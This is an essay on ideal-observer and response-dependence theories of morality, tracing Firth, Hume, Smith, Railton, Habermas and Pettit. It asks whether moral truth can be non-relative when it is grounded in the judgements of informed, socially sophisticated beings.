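# Ideal-observer theories of morality: fixed moral truth without the agreement of every rational agent

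## What it means to ground morality in someone's judgement

Ideal-observer theories belong to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. According to these theories, an act is morally good if a hypothetical judge with full information and no bias, called the ideal observer, would approve of it, and wrong if that judge would disapprove. Philosophers have read David Hume and Adam Smith as early ideal-observer theorists, and Kawall calls Roderick Firth's 1952 article perhaps the best-known explicit defence. Another variant replaces Firth's ideal observer with a community of informed and socially sophisticated beings.

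Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, traces the appeal of such accounts to two advantages together. They ground morality in the attitudes of beings with minds, so they need no mysterious property with authority of its own. They also allow that a person or a whole society can be mistaken, because they do not equate morality with whatever attitudes people happen to have. But if moral truth comes from the approval of certain judges, it is not obvious that it can be the same for everyone, including a perfectly rational being who shares none of the judges' concerns.

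### Judges and conditions

The general idea behind these theories is response-dependence, the view that a thing's moral value consists in how certain judges would respond to it under certain conditions. Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, as Pettit (2005) recounts in *Response-Dependence Theories*, with colour as the model: a thing is red if and only if it would look red under normal conditions. Humour is another easy case. On the simple view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes, the funny is whatever amuses normal humans in standard conditions. The moral version has the same shape:

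*x is good if and only if the members of O would approve of x in conditions C.*

O is the group of judges, and C is the state in which they judge. A matching formula for wrongness replaces approval with disapproval, and a more developed theory might use guilt, anger or some mixture of responses. "The members" means all of them, so an act that some members would approve of and others would disapprove of is neither good nor wrong under these formulas. Vallentyne accepts a small middle category like this, but thinks a theory that left most acts in it would be implausible.

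A membership rule says which beings belong to O. It might admit the speaker alone, the speaker's society, all human beings, or every being that can reason. C usually contains some idealisation, which replaces the judges' actual responses with those they would have if better informed, calmer or more impartial. A theorist can put the same requirement in either O or C. "Beings who know all the facts" is a rule about O, but "human beings, as they would respond if they knew all the facts" keeps an ordinary O and puts the knowledge into C. The difference matters for minds unlike ours, because the human version starts from creatures with a particular sensibility, meaning settled dispositions to feel approval, guilt, anger and the like.

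Theorists who ground morality in someone's judgement cannot define the judges and their conditions however they please. Vallentyne illustrates this with perfect squareness-detectors, hypothetical beings who perceive as square all and only the square things. A thing is then square if and only if these beings would perceive it as square. Any property at all would count as response-dependent in this way, because the description of the judges already contains the property that their responses should explain. Vallentyne suggests admitting only beings that actually exist, which would rule out a purely hypothetical observer. Pettit requires only that the theorist be able to specify the conditions independently, rather than as whatever conditions produce the right response. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, makes the same point about humour. Someone who explains the funny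 by observers' reactions cannot include a sense of the funny among the conditions of observation. Similarly, a moral theorist may suppose that the judges know every non-moral fact, but cannot simply stipulate that they know what is right.

C describes the judges and not the act, as a puzzle in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* illustrates. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs good light to judge its colour, but the chameleon turns green in good light. The observer would therefore not see red under the right conditions, although the chameleon is red now. Moral cases can raise the same problem, since someone who commits a cruelty in secret might not commit it with an all-knowing witness in the room. The judges must therefore respond to the act as it occurs, wherever they are.

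### The Euthyphro question

Even if a formula linking morality to someone's judgement is true, it leaves open which of the two explains the other. The problem goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Euthyphro proposes to Socrates that what is dear to the gods is holy (Perseus translation). Socrates points out that one god may like what another hates, so they amend the definition to "what all the gods love is pious" (summary in Project Gutenberg's edition). Socrates then asks whether the gods love the pious act because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

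Socrates and Euthyphro both accept that the gods love all pious acts and only those. They disagree about what the philosopher Crispin Wright, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, calls the order of determination. Socrates thinks the gods love an act because it is already pious by its own nature, while Euthyphro thinks the act is pious because the gods love it.

The moral formula allows the same two readings. A robust realist, who thinks that moral facts hold independently of any actual or idealised responses, can accept it as a true statement about judges who reliably detect goodness and approve of an act because it is good. An ideal-observer theorist holds that the act is good because the judges would approve. The two might consult the same judges and agree about which acts are good, but they disagree about whether those judges could be wrong. The realist thinks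 that even judges in the best conditions could in principle misread the moral facts. On the response-dependent reading, the judges can't be mistaken once C holds, because their approval makes the act good, so the theory depends entirely on the choice of O and C.

Vallentyne requires the judges' responses to be sensitive to features of the act itself, such as the pain it causes, so their approval is not a whim. An ideal-observer theorist can therefore say that torture is wrong because of the pain, meaning that the judges would disapprove of the pain. But the theorist denies that the pain would make the act wrong without any standard set by such responses.

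### What relativism is

Relativism is the view that the truth of the same moral claim varies with the speaker, the group or the person assessing it. In *Relativism*, Stojanovic compares this to motion. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to the Palais de Chaillot but moving relative to the Sun, so the question of whether it is moving has no answer until someone supplies a frame of reference. For a moral relativist, the standards of a society or a person are the frame of reference for "polygamy is wrong". Non-relativism, which Firth calls absolutism, holds instead that one standard settles a moral claim, whoever makes it.

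Philosophers of language distinguish contextualism from relativism in the narrow sense. Suppose that two speakers from groups with opposite reactions argue over whether an act is wrong. Contextualists hold that each speaker is talking about the reactions of her own group, so the two assert different things, as two people do when each says "I am hungry". Relativists in the narrow sense hold that the two assert the same thing, and that its truth depends on whose standards one uses to assess it. Both positions are relativist in the broad sense, because both allow that one speaker can truly call an act wrong while the other truly denies that the same act is wrong.

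A moral view is relativist, in the sense that matters for comparing ideal-observer theories, if the truth of a moral claim can change when the act and all its circumstances stay the same and only the speaker or assessor changes. This is different from circumstances affecting what is right. Driving on the left is wrong in France and right in Britain, but both verdicts follow from a single requirement not to endanger other people, and French and British speakers can agree on both. Moral theories often have this structure. In Richard Brandt's form of utilitarianism, an act is right if it conforms to rules that it would be useful for people to accept. He noted that the same act might then be right in one society and wrong in another, and called this a "kind of relativism" that most philosophers would find innocuous. Sturgeon (1994), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Relativism*, doubts that most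 of them would consider it relativism at all.

The other confusion is between relativism and the fact that people disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) treats deep and widespread disagreement between societies as a separate, contested empirical thesis. Such disagreement may be evidence for relativism, but it does not amount to relativism, since one of the parties may be wrong. Stojanovic argues that if a society accepts and even requires female genital mutilation, this does not by itself show that any genuine set of moral norms permits it. Agreement would not disprove relativism either, because the standard everyone shared could still be a relative one.

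Relativists are also less permissive than people often assume. They hold that some moral claims are true by one standard and false by another, but they need not say this of every claim. A relativist may say that no admissible set of norms permits genocide, though she then has to explain where that limit comes from and whether it is also relative.

### Two questions about the judges

Whether the group O changes with the speaker is a separate question from how wide O is. Stojanovic's discussion shows how much the first question matters. Suppose an act is wrong when it draws disapproval "from people". If that means "people in general", the answer is the same for every speaker, but if it means "people like us", the answer may change when a neighbouring group speaks.

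Width is a separate matter, and a narrow group can stay fixed while a wide one varies.

| | O stays the same whoever speaks | O changes with the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow O** | The citizens of one named city | The speaker's own society |
| **Wide O** | Every rational agent | Every member of the speaker's species |

If the judges are the citizens of one named city, the same standard applies to a citizen, a foreigner and a visitor from another planet when they call an act wrong. The theory is not relativist, even if the choice of city is absurd. If the judges are the speaker's whole species, the theory is relativist even though the group may have billions of members, because a human and an alien could each speak truly while seeming to contradict each other. The size of the group therefore doesn't determine whether a theory is relativist. The argument that a limited group of judges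 can supply non-relative moral truths starts from this point. It also explains why ideal-observer theories can be either relativist or non-relativist. Sturgeon classes Firth's theory as non-relativist and notes that Brandt, in his exchange with Firth, favoured a relativist version.

O can also vary with the person whose act is being judged. Vallentyne's example is the view that an act is wrong if the members of the agent's own society would disapprove of it. Every speaker then reaches the same verdict on a given act, but the general claim that torture is wrong might be true of acts in one society but not in another.

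### How far a moral claim reaches

Saying that a moral claim "applies" to someone can mean that the claim is true of her acts, that she has a reason to comply with it, or that she would be moved to comply. Philippa Foot's cases, which Michael Smith retells in his contribution to the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), help to distinguish these meanings. If you tell a man he should catch the noon train because he wants to go home, you must take it back if he stops wanting to go. But it remains true that a cruel man should not be cruel, even if kindness would serve no desire or interest of his.

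It does not follow that the cruel man has a categorical reason to be kind, meaning a reason he has whatever his desires or aims. Foot shows this with an example from etiquette. A man who receives a letter written in the third person should, by the rules, answer in the third person. If he answers in the first, he has broken the rule whether or not he cares about it, but nobody would call him irrational. A standard can thus apply to what someone does without giving him a categorical reason to follow it. Foot challenges anyone who thinks morality is different to say how, and Smith argues that it is.

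A person can also have a reason to do something without being moved to do it. Smith cites Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, apathy or despair may leave a person unmoved by a good that she plainly sees. Conversely, a threat may move someone with no concern for morality to behave well, but then her reason lasts only as long as the threat does.

Not everyone accepts that the three are independent. Gilbert Harman, a leading relativist, argues that judging that a person ought to do something implies that she has motivating reasons to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism, many philosophers reply that a moral judgement can apply to a person whether or not it motivates her.

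To illustrate these distinctions, we can consider how the claim that torturing a stranger for amusement is wrong applies to three beings. The first is an ordinary human being, who feels pity, guilt and indignation and has grown up among people who feel them too.

The next is a member of an intelligent alien species that lives in groups. Bostrom (2012) suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* that such creatures might, like us, be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and perhaps care about reputation. Suppose their emotions otherwise differ from ours, and a stranger's pain stirs nothing like human pity in them. This description leaves open how they would respond after full and impartial reflection.

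The last is a solitary planner that wants only to count grains of sand. Bostrom's original is an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, but all that matters for moral theory is that the being plans superbly and cares about nothing else. The planner does not care about amusement, so suppose it tortures a stranger to entertain an onlooker who has promised to help with the counting. Under many membership rules this planner is an outsider, a rational agent outside O who does not share the judges' concerns. The alien might be an outsider or a judge, depending on the rule.

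Calling the planner rational here means only that it has coherent aims and beliefs and is good at choosing effective means. Some philosophers think rationality requires more. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, and who would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, however skilfully the man planned around it. Bostrom takes no side on that, and he allows that there may be moral facts that any fully rational agent would grasp and be moved by. But he argues that a being could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack whatever else such rationality requires.

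## Firth's ideal observer

Roderick Firth's 1952 article *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* takes the general formula for response-dependence and puts one kind of judge into it. Firth, an American philosopher, wanted to explain what people mean when they call an act right or wrong, and he wanted the words to mean the same thing whoever uses them. His analysis turns a moral statement into a statement about a reaction:

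*"x is right" means that any ideal observer would approve of x under certain conditions.*

"Approve" is a placeholder here. Firth's own wording, quoted in Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, leaves both the moral word and the reaction open, so "wrong" and "good" can follow the same pattern with a different reaction. The word "would" makes the statement conditional, so it can be true even if no ideal observer exists, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water. Firth remarked that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God", but an atheist can accept his analysis.

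The analysis is hard to defend as a theory of meaning, since many people who call an act wrong have never thought about an omniscient observer. Other philosophers have used such an observer for different purposes. Ben-Moshe notes that Brandt mainly wanted a standard for telling correct moral judgements from incorrect ones, whatever the people making them had in mind. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, rejects the analysis of existing concepts altogether and proposes a revised concept of moral value. Firth could therefore be wrong about what moral words mean and still have described an observer whose reactions settle what is right.

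### The observer's traits

Firth built the observer from standards that people already apply to moral judges. We sometimes decline to judge a case because we can't picture it properly, and we trust some people's moral judgement more than others' for similar reasons. The ideal observer has these qualifications without limit. In Campbell's summary, the observer is omniscient, omnipercipient, disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human. To see what each trait does, suppose a town councillor has to judge a plan to replace a street of rented houses with a hospital.

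The councillor might not know that most of the tenants have nowhere else to go. An observer who knows every non-moral fact would know this. Requiring knowledge of only the relevant facts would risk making the definition circular, because deciding which facts are morally relevant already takes a moral judgement. An omniscient observer knows the relevant facts, whichever they are. Brandt later proposed a way to define "relevantly informed" without circularity, which, according to Campbell, would remove the need for omniscience.

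The councillor might also know that two hundred people will lose their homes and still have no vivid idea of what this will be like for them. Firth therefore makes the observer omnipercipient, with extraordinary powers of imagination. He points out that moralists have often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination, and that some have said we fail to treat strangers like brothers because we imagine their joys and sorrows less vividly.

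If the councillor owns land next to the site, the prospect of profit may sway her. A disinterested observer has no such stake in the outcome. Even without a stake, the councillor may hate one of the tenants, and the requirement that the observer be dispassionate removes the influence of such feelings. It can't remove all feeling, since the analysis depends on how the observer reacts, so it makes most sense as a ban on emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy or a personal grudge. Jonathan Harrison, who published a commentary on Firth's article in 1956, still disagreed with the requirement. He found Adam Smith's spectator more plausible because sympathy stirs that spectator's passions.

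She may also condemn the plan on Monday and welcome an exactly similar plan for another street on Tuesday. If the observer were inconsistent in this way, its reactions would set no stable standard for either plan.

The requirement that the observer be otherwise human, or "normal", supplies the feelings with which the observer reacts. Without it, the planner that wants only to count sand might qualify. The planner could know every fact about the demolition, picture the tenants' distress in detail, favour nobody and treat like cases alike, and still feel nothing, unless imagining a pain vividly enough already brings some concern about it. Firth's observer disapproves of cruelty because it keeps an ordinary human temperament alongside its idealised traits.

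Firth leaves moral facts out of what the observer knows, because a judge who already knew what is wrong could not help to explain wrongness. He also leaves out love and compassion. He didn't think including them would be a logical mistake, but he doubted that they make someone a better judge, even if they make someone a better person. Their value to a judge seemed to him to come from the knowledge and disinterestedness that accompany them, which the observer already has. Some readers have overlooked this omission. Campbell points out that R. M. Hare described the ideal observer as equally benevolent to everyone affected, and cited only Firth for the view.

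Harrison later argued that including any substantive character trait in the definition makes it circular. That seems too strong for compassion, which can be described in purely psychological terms as distress at another's suffering and a wish to relieve it. But a theorist who gives the observer compassion rather than ambition because compassion is a virtue is relying on a moral judgement to define the observer.

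### Absolutist and dispositional

According to Campbell, Firth counts a theory as relativistic if its analysis of moral statements depends essentially on egocentric terms, such as "I", "my" or "we", whose meaning varies with the speaker. A theory is absolutist if its analysis contains no such terms.

Suppose Ines and Karl, who come from different societies, argue about a doctor who hid a fatal diagnosis from a patient. Ines says the act was right, and Karl says it wasn't. Ines and her society approve of such acts, while Karl and his society do not. Whether they contradict each other depends on what "the act was right" means.

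| Meaning of "the act was right" | What Ines asserts | What Karl denies | Can both be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I approve of it | Ines approves of it | Karl approves of it | Yes |
| My society approves of it | Ines's society approves of it | Karl's society approves of it | Yes |
| Any ideal observer would approve of it | Any ideal observer would approve of it | Any ideal observer would approve of it | No |

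If Ines is only reporting her own approval when she calls an act right, Karl can agree that she approves of it and still deny that it was right. An analysis in terms of what "my society" approves of does somewhat better, because two members of one society can contradict each other. But a survey of their society could then settle their argument, and Ines still wouldn't contradict a foreigner like Karl. A reformer who calls a practice wrong while admitting that her whole society approves of it would also be contradicting herself. On Firth's analysis, Ines affirms what Karl denies, so they can't both be correct.

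A theory can pass this test with judges far less idealised than Firth's. Campbell describes a 1944 analysis by C. D. Broad on which an act is right if it would evoke a favourable moral emotion in any human being who might ever contemplate it. Broad's judges must be free from ignorance and delusion, but they are still recognisably human. Like Firth's, his analysis contains no egocentric term, so the observer's godlike knowledge does not explain why Firth's theory is absolutist.

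Firth's analysis is non-relativist only if "otherwise normal" contains no implicit egocentric term. If the phrase means "normal for the speaker's species", the theory is relativist. Campbell's phrase "otherwise human" fixes the species, which makes the theory non-relativist, but then an alien can't become a judge, however well informed and impartial it is.

The theory is also dispositional, because it makes moral truth depend on how an observer would react, not on how anyone has reacted. Theories that tie moral truth to someone's mental states often struggle to explain how people and communities can genuinely disagree. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this problem because it is both absolute and dispositional, and that it needs both features to do so.

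Removing one of them shows why both matter. Suppose "the act was right" meant "most people alive in 1952 approved of acts of this kind". This contains no egocentric term, so Ines and Karl could contradict each other. But once they accepted the same survey results, they would have nothing left to argue about. If they are talking about what an ideal observer would feel, they can still disagree after agreeing about everyone's actual attitudes and every detail of what the doctor did. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, quotes Brandt's list of the theory's merits, which includes this last point. Brandt also thought that Firth improved on the emotive theory, which treats moral judgements as expressions of feeling, because a person's moral judgements do not always match her attitudes. For example, Ines might judge that a lie was wrong but feel pleased about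 it.

The 2022 argument explains how Ines and Karl can contradict each other, but it does not show that ideal observers would agree with either of them. If the observers were divided over the doctor's act, as Brandt suspected they could be, the act would be neither right nor wrong.

### Hume and Smith as forerunners

Harman (1986), in *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, counts Francis Hutcheson with Hume and Smith among the eighteenth-century Scottish philosophers who explored theories of this type. Hutcheson stated part of Firth's formula in 1728, when he wrote that, in one sense, a person is obliged to act if every spectator would have to approve of the act after considering all its circumstances. Hutcheson gave his spectators a moral sense, an inner capacity to take pleasure in virtue, whereas Firth's observer has no special moral faculty.

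Hume started from sympathy, through which other people's pleasures and pains affect us. The pain of someone far away moves us less than the same pain nearby. If each of us judged people only from our own position, we would constantly contradict one another and could hardly talk about anyone's character. So, Hume wrote, we settle on "steady and general points of view" and place ourselves there in thought. On Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's reading, which Kawall discusses, someone who takes up this general point of view considers how a person's character tends to affect the "narrow circle" of people around him, but need not know all of its actual effects.

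Smith described in more detail how we come to judge from such a standpoint. We imagine ourselves in another person's situation and approve of his feelings if they match what we then feel. Other people judge us in the same way, and we learn to judge ourselves as they do. But some of them are ill informed or have a stake in the matter, and we want to deserve praise as well as receive it. We therefore imagine a fair and well-informed bystander who has no connection with either side. Smith called this impartial spectator "conscience".

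Smith also noticed that standards differ between countries. He wrote that a degree of politeness that would be highly esteemed in Russia would seem rude and barbaric at the French court. This raises the question of whether each society has its own impartial spectator. Ben-Moshe goes beyond Smith's text and answers that people first develop a spectator who applies their society's standards fairly. They can then develop a universal spectator who considers everyone's interests, including those of slaves whom the society does not count as people. This universal spectator can therefore condemn slavery.

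Firth kept the impartial judge of Hume and Smith but changed most of the rest of their accounts. Hume and Smith described a standpoint that people can at least try to take up, while Firth gave his observer knowledge that no human could have. He also stipulated his observer's traits, whereas Smith's spectator develops through life among people who judge one another. Campbell's comparison suggests that the imaginative power Smith included in sympathy survives in omnipercipience. Ben-Moshe thinks that Firth went too far by cutting the observer off from human sensibilities, and that this leaves it unclear how we could learn the observer's reactions or why they should bind or motivate us.

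### Knowing what the observer would feel

Sayre-McCord develops the worry about knowledge to explain why Hume would not have wanted an ideal observer as his standard. He argues that we can't occupy the observer's position, and that we can't anticipate its reactions because nobody knows all the subtle and long-term effects of a person's character. People who sincerely tried to work out what the observer would feel would therefore disagree just as much as before. Linda Zagzebski adds that anyone can try to be impartial, but that it is much harder to imagine being omniscient and omnipercipient, let alone how one would then respond.

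Kawall replies that these critics treat an account of what makes acts right as if it were a method for deciding what to do. As Cynthia Stark had already pointed out, Firth never tells people to imitate the observer. A father who runs into a burning house to save his child may act rightly without consulting an imaginary spectator. When we want to know what is right, we only have to predict the observer's reaction, and we can do that without sharing the observer's abilities, just as we can predict how a bat will react without having echolocation.

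Our predictions don't have to be certain either. Kawall relies on reliabilism, the view that a belief can count as knowledge if the method that produced it usually gets things right. The method can be an ordinary one, such as talking to other people. Marilyn Friedman, who criticises appeals to ideal observers, recommends this because others may notice a prejudice that we can't see in ourselves. Kawall sees no reason why an ideal-observer theorist can't take her advice.

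An important difference from the bat case is that zoologists can check their predictions against actual bats, while nobody can check a moral prediction against an actual ideal observer. A reliabilist can say that we may have moral knowledge without being able to check it, but whether we do depends on whether our reactions in fact resemble the observer's.

In easy cases we have good reason to think they do. Torture horrifies people who know a great deal about it, and nothing suggests that learning more would reconcile them to it. It also helps that Firth's observer has an otherwise normal temperament. Omnipercipience is harder, because no human being has ever been vividly aware of everyone's suffering at once. An observer with a normal temperament might respond with boundless pity or with numbness, and more information about a particular case would not tell us which.

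Kawall also considers whether an omniscient observer might react to facts that seem absurdly irrelevant to us. Its view of a white lie might depend, for example, on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. He compares this possibility to the evil demon of sceptical philosophy, which we can't rule out but have no reason to take seriously. In support, he cites people of outstanding moral character, such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for the homeless. She took the suffering of the poor very seriously and showed no interest in the motion of comets. Kawall argues that anyone who thinks more knowledge or virtue would have reversed her priorities has to explain why.

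This argument works best for an observer Kawall himself describes, who is both omniscient and virtuous. Day's reactions are good evidence of how a perfectly compassionate judge would react, but weaker evidence about Firth's observer, because Firth deliberately left compassion out. He would have to say that Day judged well because she knew poor people's lives closely and had no selfish interest in the matter. That may be true, but someone could have both advantages and care much less than she did.

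Even in ordinary life, we can't know some facts, such as the motives of a skilled liar or consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Kawall accepts that we may then fail to know what is right, but he blames human limits rather than the theory. Utilitarians can't foresee every consequence either, and Kantians can struggle to say which principles could serve as universal laws.

Kawall separates right acts from justified ones because it would be unfair to blame people for missing what they could not have known. An act is justified if it is appropriate given what the agent could have known, and praise and blame depend on whether the act was justified. He imagines a lunatic who puts fluoride in a village's water supply to poison everyone but happens to add the ideal amount for healthy teeth. The lunatic has done the right thing, but he deserves no praise for it.

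Kawall doubts that Hume's general point of view is any easier to reach. People's motives are often hidden from their friends and families too, and a politician's "narrow circle" may include a whole country. Two people can also disagree while each believes they have reached the general point of view, with no agreed way to tell which of them has. To the extent that it is easier to reach, he argues, this is because it leaves out facts that matter. That is a fair objection to a standard of moral truth. But on Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume wanted a common standard that people could use to coordinate their judgements, and a standard that leaves out some facts may serve that purpose better than one that nobody can apply with confidence.

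## A community of informed, social judges

Firth's formula covers any ideal observer, so it already allows for more than one judge. But each observer reacts alone and could have all the required traits without ever meeting anyone else. The members of a community live together, depend on one another's help, care how the others react to them, and have to work out what they may expect of each other.

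The feelings of Firth's observer come from its human temperament. If the judges' feelings come instead from living with others, the judges need not be human. They need not be omniscient either, because they only have to know the relevant facts and can tell each other what they have missed. They can also point out each other's prejudices, as Friedman recommended. To avoid the circularity that worried Firth, a theorist can count a fact as relevant if learning it would change how the judges respond.

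### Railton's social point of view

The American philosopher Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with what is good for one person and builds up to what is right. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning. Railton then asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's position. The answer is clear liquids, so drinking them is in Lonnie's objective interest. Asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself would not help. He doesn't want more information, for instance, because he already has all of it, but Lonnie would benefit from some.

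Many acts affect several people whose interests conflict. Moral judgement does not simply let the strongest of them win, so Railton identifies it with what is rational from a "social point of view". Put as a formula:

*x is right to the extent that it comes close to what it would be rational to approve of, with full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone affected counted equally.*

Judging the plan to replace a street of rented houses with a hospital requires comparing the tenants' interest in keeping their homes with the patients' interest in treatment nearby. Railton suggests imagining oneself in each position and asking where getting one's way would matter more. He assumes that fully informed people would give much the same answer, which he admits is a strong assumption.

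The requirement of full and vivid information recalls Firth's omniscient and omnipercipient observer, but Railton does not have to give his judge a temperament. The interests of the tenants and patients determine the answer, so nobody has to guess whether a being aware of all their suffering would respond with pity or numbness. A smaller version of that problem remains because, as Railton acknowledges, so much knowledge might change what Lonnie cares about. Lonnie-Plus would then be a poor guide to what is good for Lonnie.

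On Railton's account, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear liquids good for him. Those facts also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want, but his wanting the liquids does not make them good for Lonnie. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might give a certain rate of decay a probability of one in five, but she would do so because of the laws of physics and the state of the sample, and her judgement would not make the probability one in five. On what is good for a person, then, Railton sides with Socrates against Euthyphro, and his theory is not response-dependent in the way that Firth's is. Still, many of the facts he has in mind concern what people are disposed to want and enjoy, so moral truth still depends on the minds of the people an act affects.

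Railton also argues that moral facts can help explain history. If a society ignores the interests of one group, that group may become alienated or rebellious, even while everyone believes the society is just. The group's resistance then pressures the society to take more account of those interests in its norms. Railton cites rebellions against feudal estates and later movements for suffrage, civil rights and collective bargaining. He does not claim progress is inevitable, and points out that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

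This kind of pressure favours groups that can organise resistance. Children and future generations cannot, so Railton has to rely on other people identifying with them. The historical examples are good evidence that norms respond to organised resistance, but weaker evidence that norms move towards counting everyone's interests equally.

Railton accepts that a rational person may have no reason to be moral. In his view, people's reasons to act come from their ends, and someone's ends may conflict with justice. He borrows Hume's sensible knave, who cheats whenever it suits him. The knave can say "Yes, my attitude is unjust" and add "But what is that to me?" without misunderstanding what he has said.

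This does not make Railton a relativist, because he separates three questions that philosophers often conflate. He thinks moral requirements do not give every rational agent a reason to comply, but that they apply even to agents who lack such a reason. He also thinks their truth does not depend directly on norms that a person or a society has adopted. He writes that it could be true that he ought to be more generous even if generosity would serve none of his ends or objective interests, because what is right depends on a point of view that includes other people's interests as well as his own.

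He compares morality with logic. Someone may have confused two old acquaintances and so hold contradictory beliefs about one of them. If the confusion never affects anything they do, they may have no reason to look for it, but their beliefs are still inconsistent. Foot made the same point with etiquette. The comparison does not show that morality has the same standing as logic, since a contradiction guarantees that someone has a false belief, while Knave need not believe anything false.

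Railton calls his standpoint "impartial yet human". He thinks morality needs no deeper basis than facts about human beings, their environment and what matters to them. His theory is therefore broad enough to condemn a society that ignores its neighbours, but how it applies to aliens is unclear. An alien's interests might count whenever a human act affects it, since his formula covers everyone affected. A standard grounded only in facts about human beings gives less guidance on what one alien may do to another.

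### Agreement and social practice

Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, replaced the judge's reaction with an agreement among the people concerned. In his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if all those it affects could accept the consequences of everyone following it. They would have to agree in a discussion open to all of them, where nobody lies or makes threats and people are persuaded only by the better argument. Even an observer who could picture the tenants' distress perfectly could not replace them in this discussion. Habermas thought that people have to speak for their own interests and hear what others make of them, which no one can do alone in thought.

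Habermas mainly idealises the conversation rather than the judges, who enter it with the knowledge and interests they have. They accept or reject a norm for reasons they can defend to the others, while Firth's observer simply approves or disapproves. But Habermas comes close to response-dependence, because he held that the rightness of a norm, unlike the truth of a claim about the physical world, consists in its being acceptable under ideal conditions of this kind. The group whose agreement matters depends on whom the norm affects, not on who is speaking, so his view is not relativist.

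This result depends on the ideal conditions. Milo (1995), in *Contractarian Constructivism*, discusses a group of British moral realists who hold that the consensus behind a community's moral practices determines when its moral judgements are true. They also deny that anyone can reach an objective standpoint beyond particular practices. Milo argues that these two claims together tend towards relativism. If two towns had settled on opposite views of slavery, each town's view would be true by the standard of its own consensus. Habermas can reject the slaveholding town's consensus because the slaves had no say in it.

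The sand-counting planner raises a different problem for Habermas. It can argue, and a ban on torture affects it because it would lose the onlooker's help. If the planner could block any norm that slows its counting, hardly any norms would be valid. Habermas distinguishes a genuine agreement, which the parties accept for the same reasons, from a compromise, which each accepts for its own reasons. The planner can only offer compromises. But if Habermas discounts its refusal on that ground, he needs something like a membership rule after all, to separate those looking for shared reasons from those only bargaining.

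Philip Pettit, who had written about response-dependence, later explained how morality could arise from social life. In *The Birth of Ethics* (2018), he imagines a society called Erewhon whose members have a language but no moral concepts. They gain a great deal if others can rely on them. A woman who merely reports that she intends to help with the harvest can later excuse herself by saying that she misread her own mind or changed it. If she pledges to help, she gives up both excuses, so her neighbours have more reason to rely on her word. Pettit argues that through practices like this one, the members would come to speak for one another as well as for themselves, to judge from a shared standpoint what is desirable, and to hold each other responsible for falling short of it.

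Pettit's story explains how creatures without moral concepts could acquire them, but a theory of idealised judges must explain what makes a moral claim true. The history of a concept does not settle that, because the people of Erewhon might develop the concept of wrongness and still apply it badly. But the story suggests that moral responses might depend more on social life than on human biology, since pledging is useful to any creatures that need partners and can lose them. The planner might also learn to make pledges if it needed help for long enough, so taking part in such practices does not guarantee that a being will care about the people it deals with.

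### Wider than humanity, narrower than all rational agents

The widest version of the community view drops the restriction to human beings but does not admit every being that can reason:

*x is wrong if and only if the members of a hypothetical community of informed, socially sophisticated beings would disapprove of x after reflecting on it together.*

The community includes every kind of being that meets the description, whatever its species. The parallel formula for goodness replaces disapproval with approval.

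Most of the difficulty lies in the phrase "socially sophisticated". If it meant "fair" or "decent", the theory would be circular. The theorist might instead list abilities, such as working out what others believe and feel, keeping track of who has done what to whom, and cooperating over long periods. But Knave has all these abilities and relies on them to cheat. The planner could acquire them too, if it found that understanding society helped it count sand. Both would then be judges, and their indifference would stop many cruel acts from being wrong.

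The rule must therefore include dispositions as well as abilities. A socially sophisticated being, in this fuller sense, takes part in a shared life and cares about it. It feels something like approval or resentment at how members of its group treat one another, gives some weight to their complaints, and is ready to hold itself to the standards it applies to them. A psychologist could describe these dispositions, as they could compassion, without using moral terms.

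The definition of the judges can include too much. If it included hatred of torture, the theorist could prove in one line that torture is wrong, but the judges would be like Vallentyne's perfect squareness-detectors, who perceive as square whatever is square. The dispositions in the rule have to be general enough to leave open what the members will think of a particular act. A further problem is whether these are the right dispositions or merely the ones we happen to admire.

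The intelligent alien may well qualify under this rule. It lives in a group, is loyal to it and resents free-riders. A stranger's pain does not move it now, but the judges' responses count only once they are informed and have reflected, partly with others who feel differently. Knave is human but does not qualify.

The rule determines who judges, and the judges decide which beings deserve protection. Babies and dogs are neither informed nor socially sophisticated, but the members of the community can still disapprove of cruelty to them. If the members would disapprove, such cruelty is wrong.

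### One standard for every speaker

Suppose the human says that torturing a stranger for amusement is wrong, and the alien replies that it isn't. On the community view, the human is claiming that informed, socially sophisticated beings would disapprove of the torture, and the alien is denying it, so they can't both be right. If the planner joins in, it is also talking about those judges, although it is not one of them.

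The membership rule and the conditions of judgement do not vary with the speaker. Whether the judges would disapprove of a given act is therefore the same for everyone, and so is whether the act is wrong, since its wrongness consists in the fact that they would disapprove. The theory thus passes Firth's test for absolutism with no reference to omniscience or human nature.

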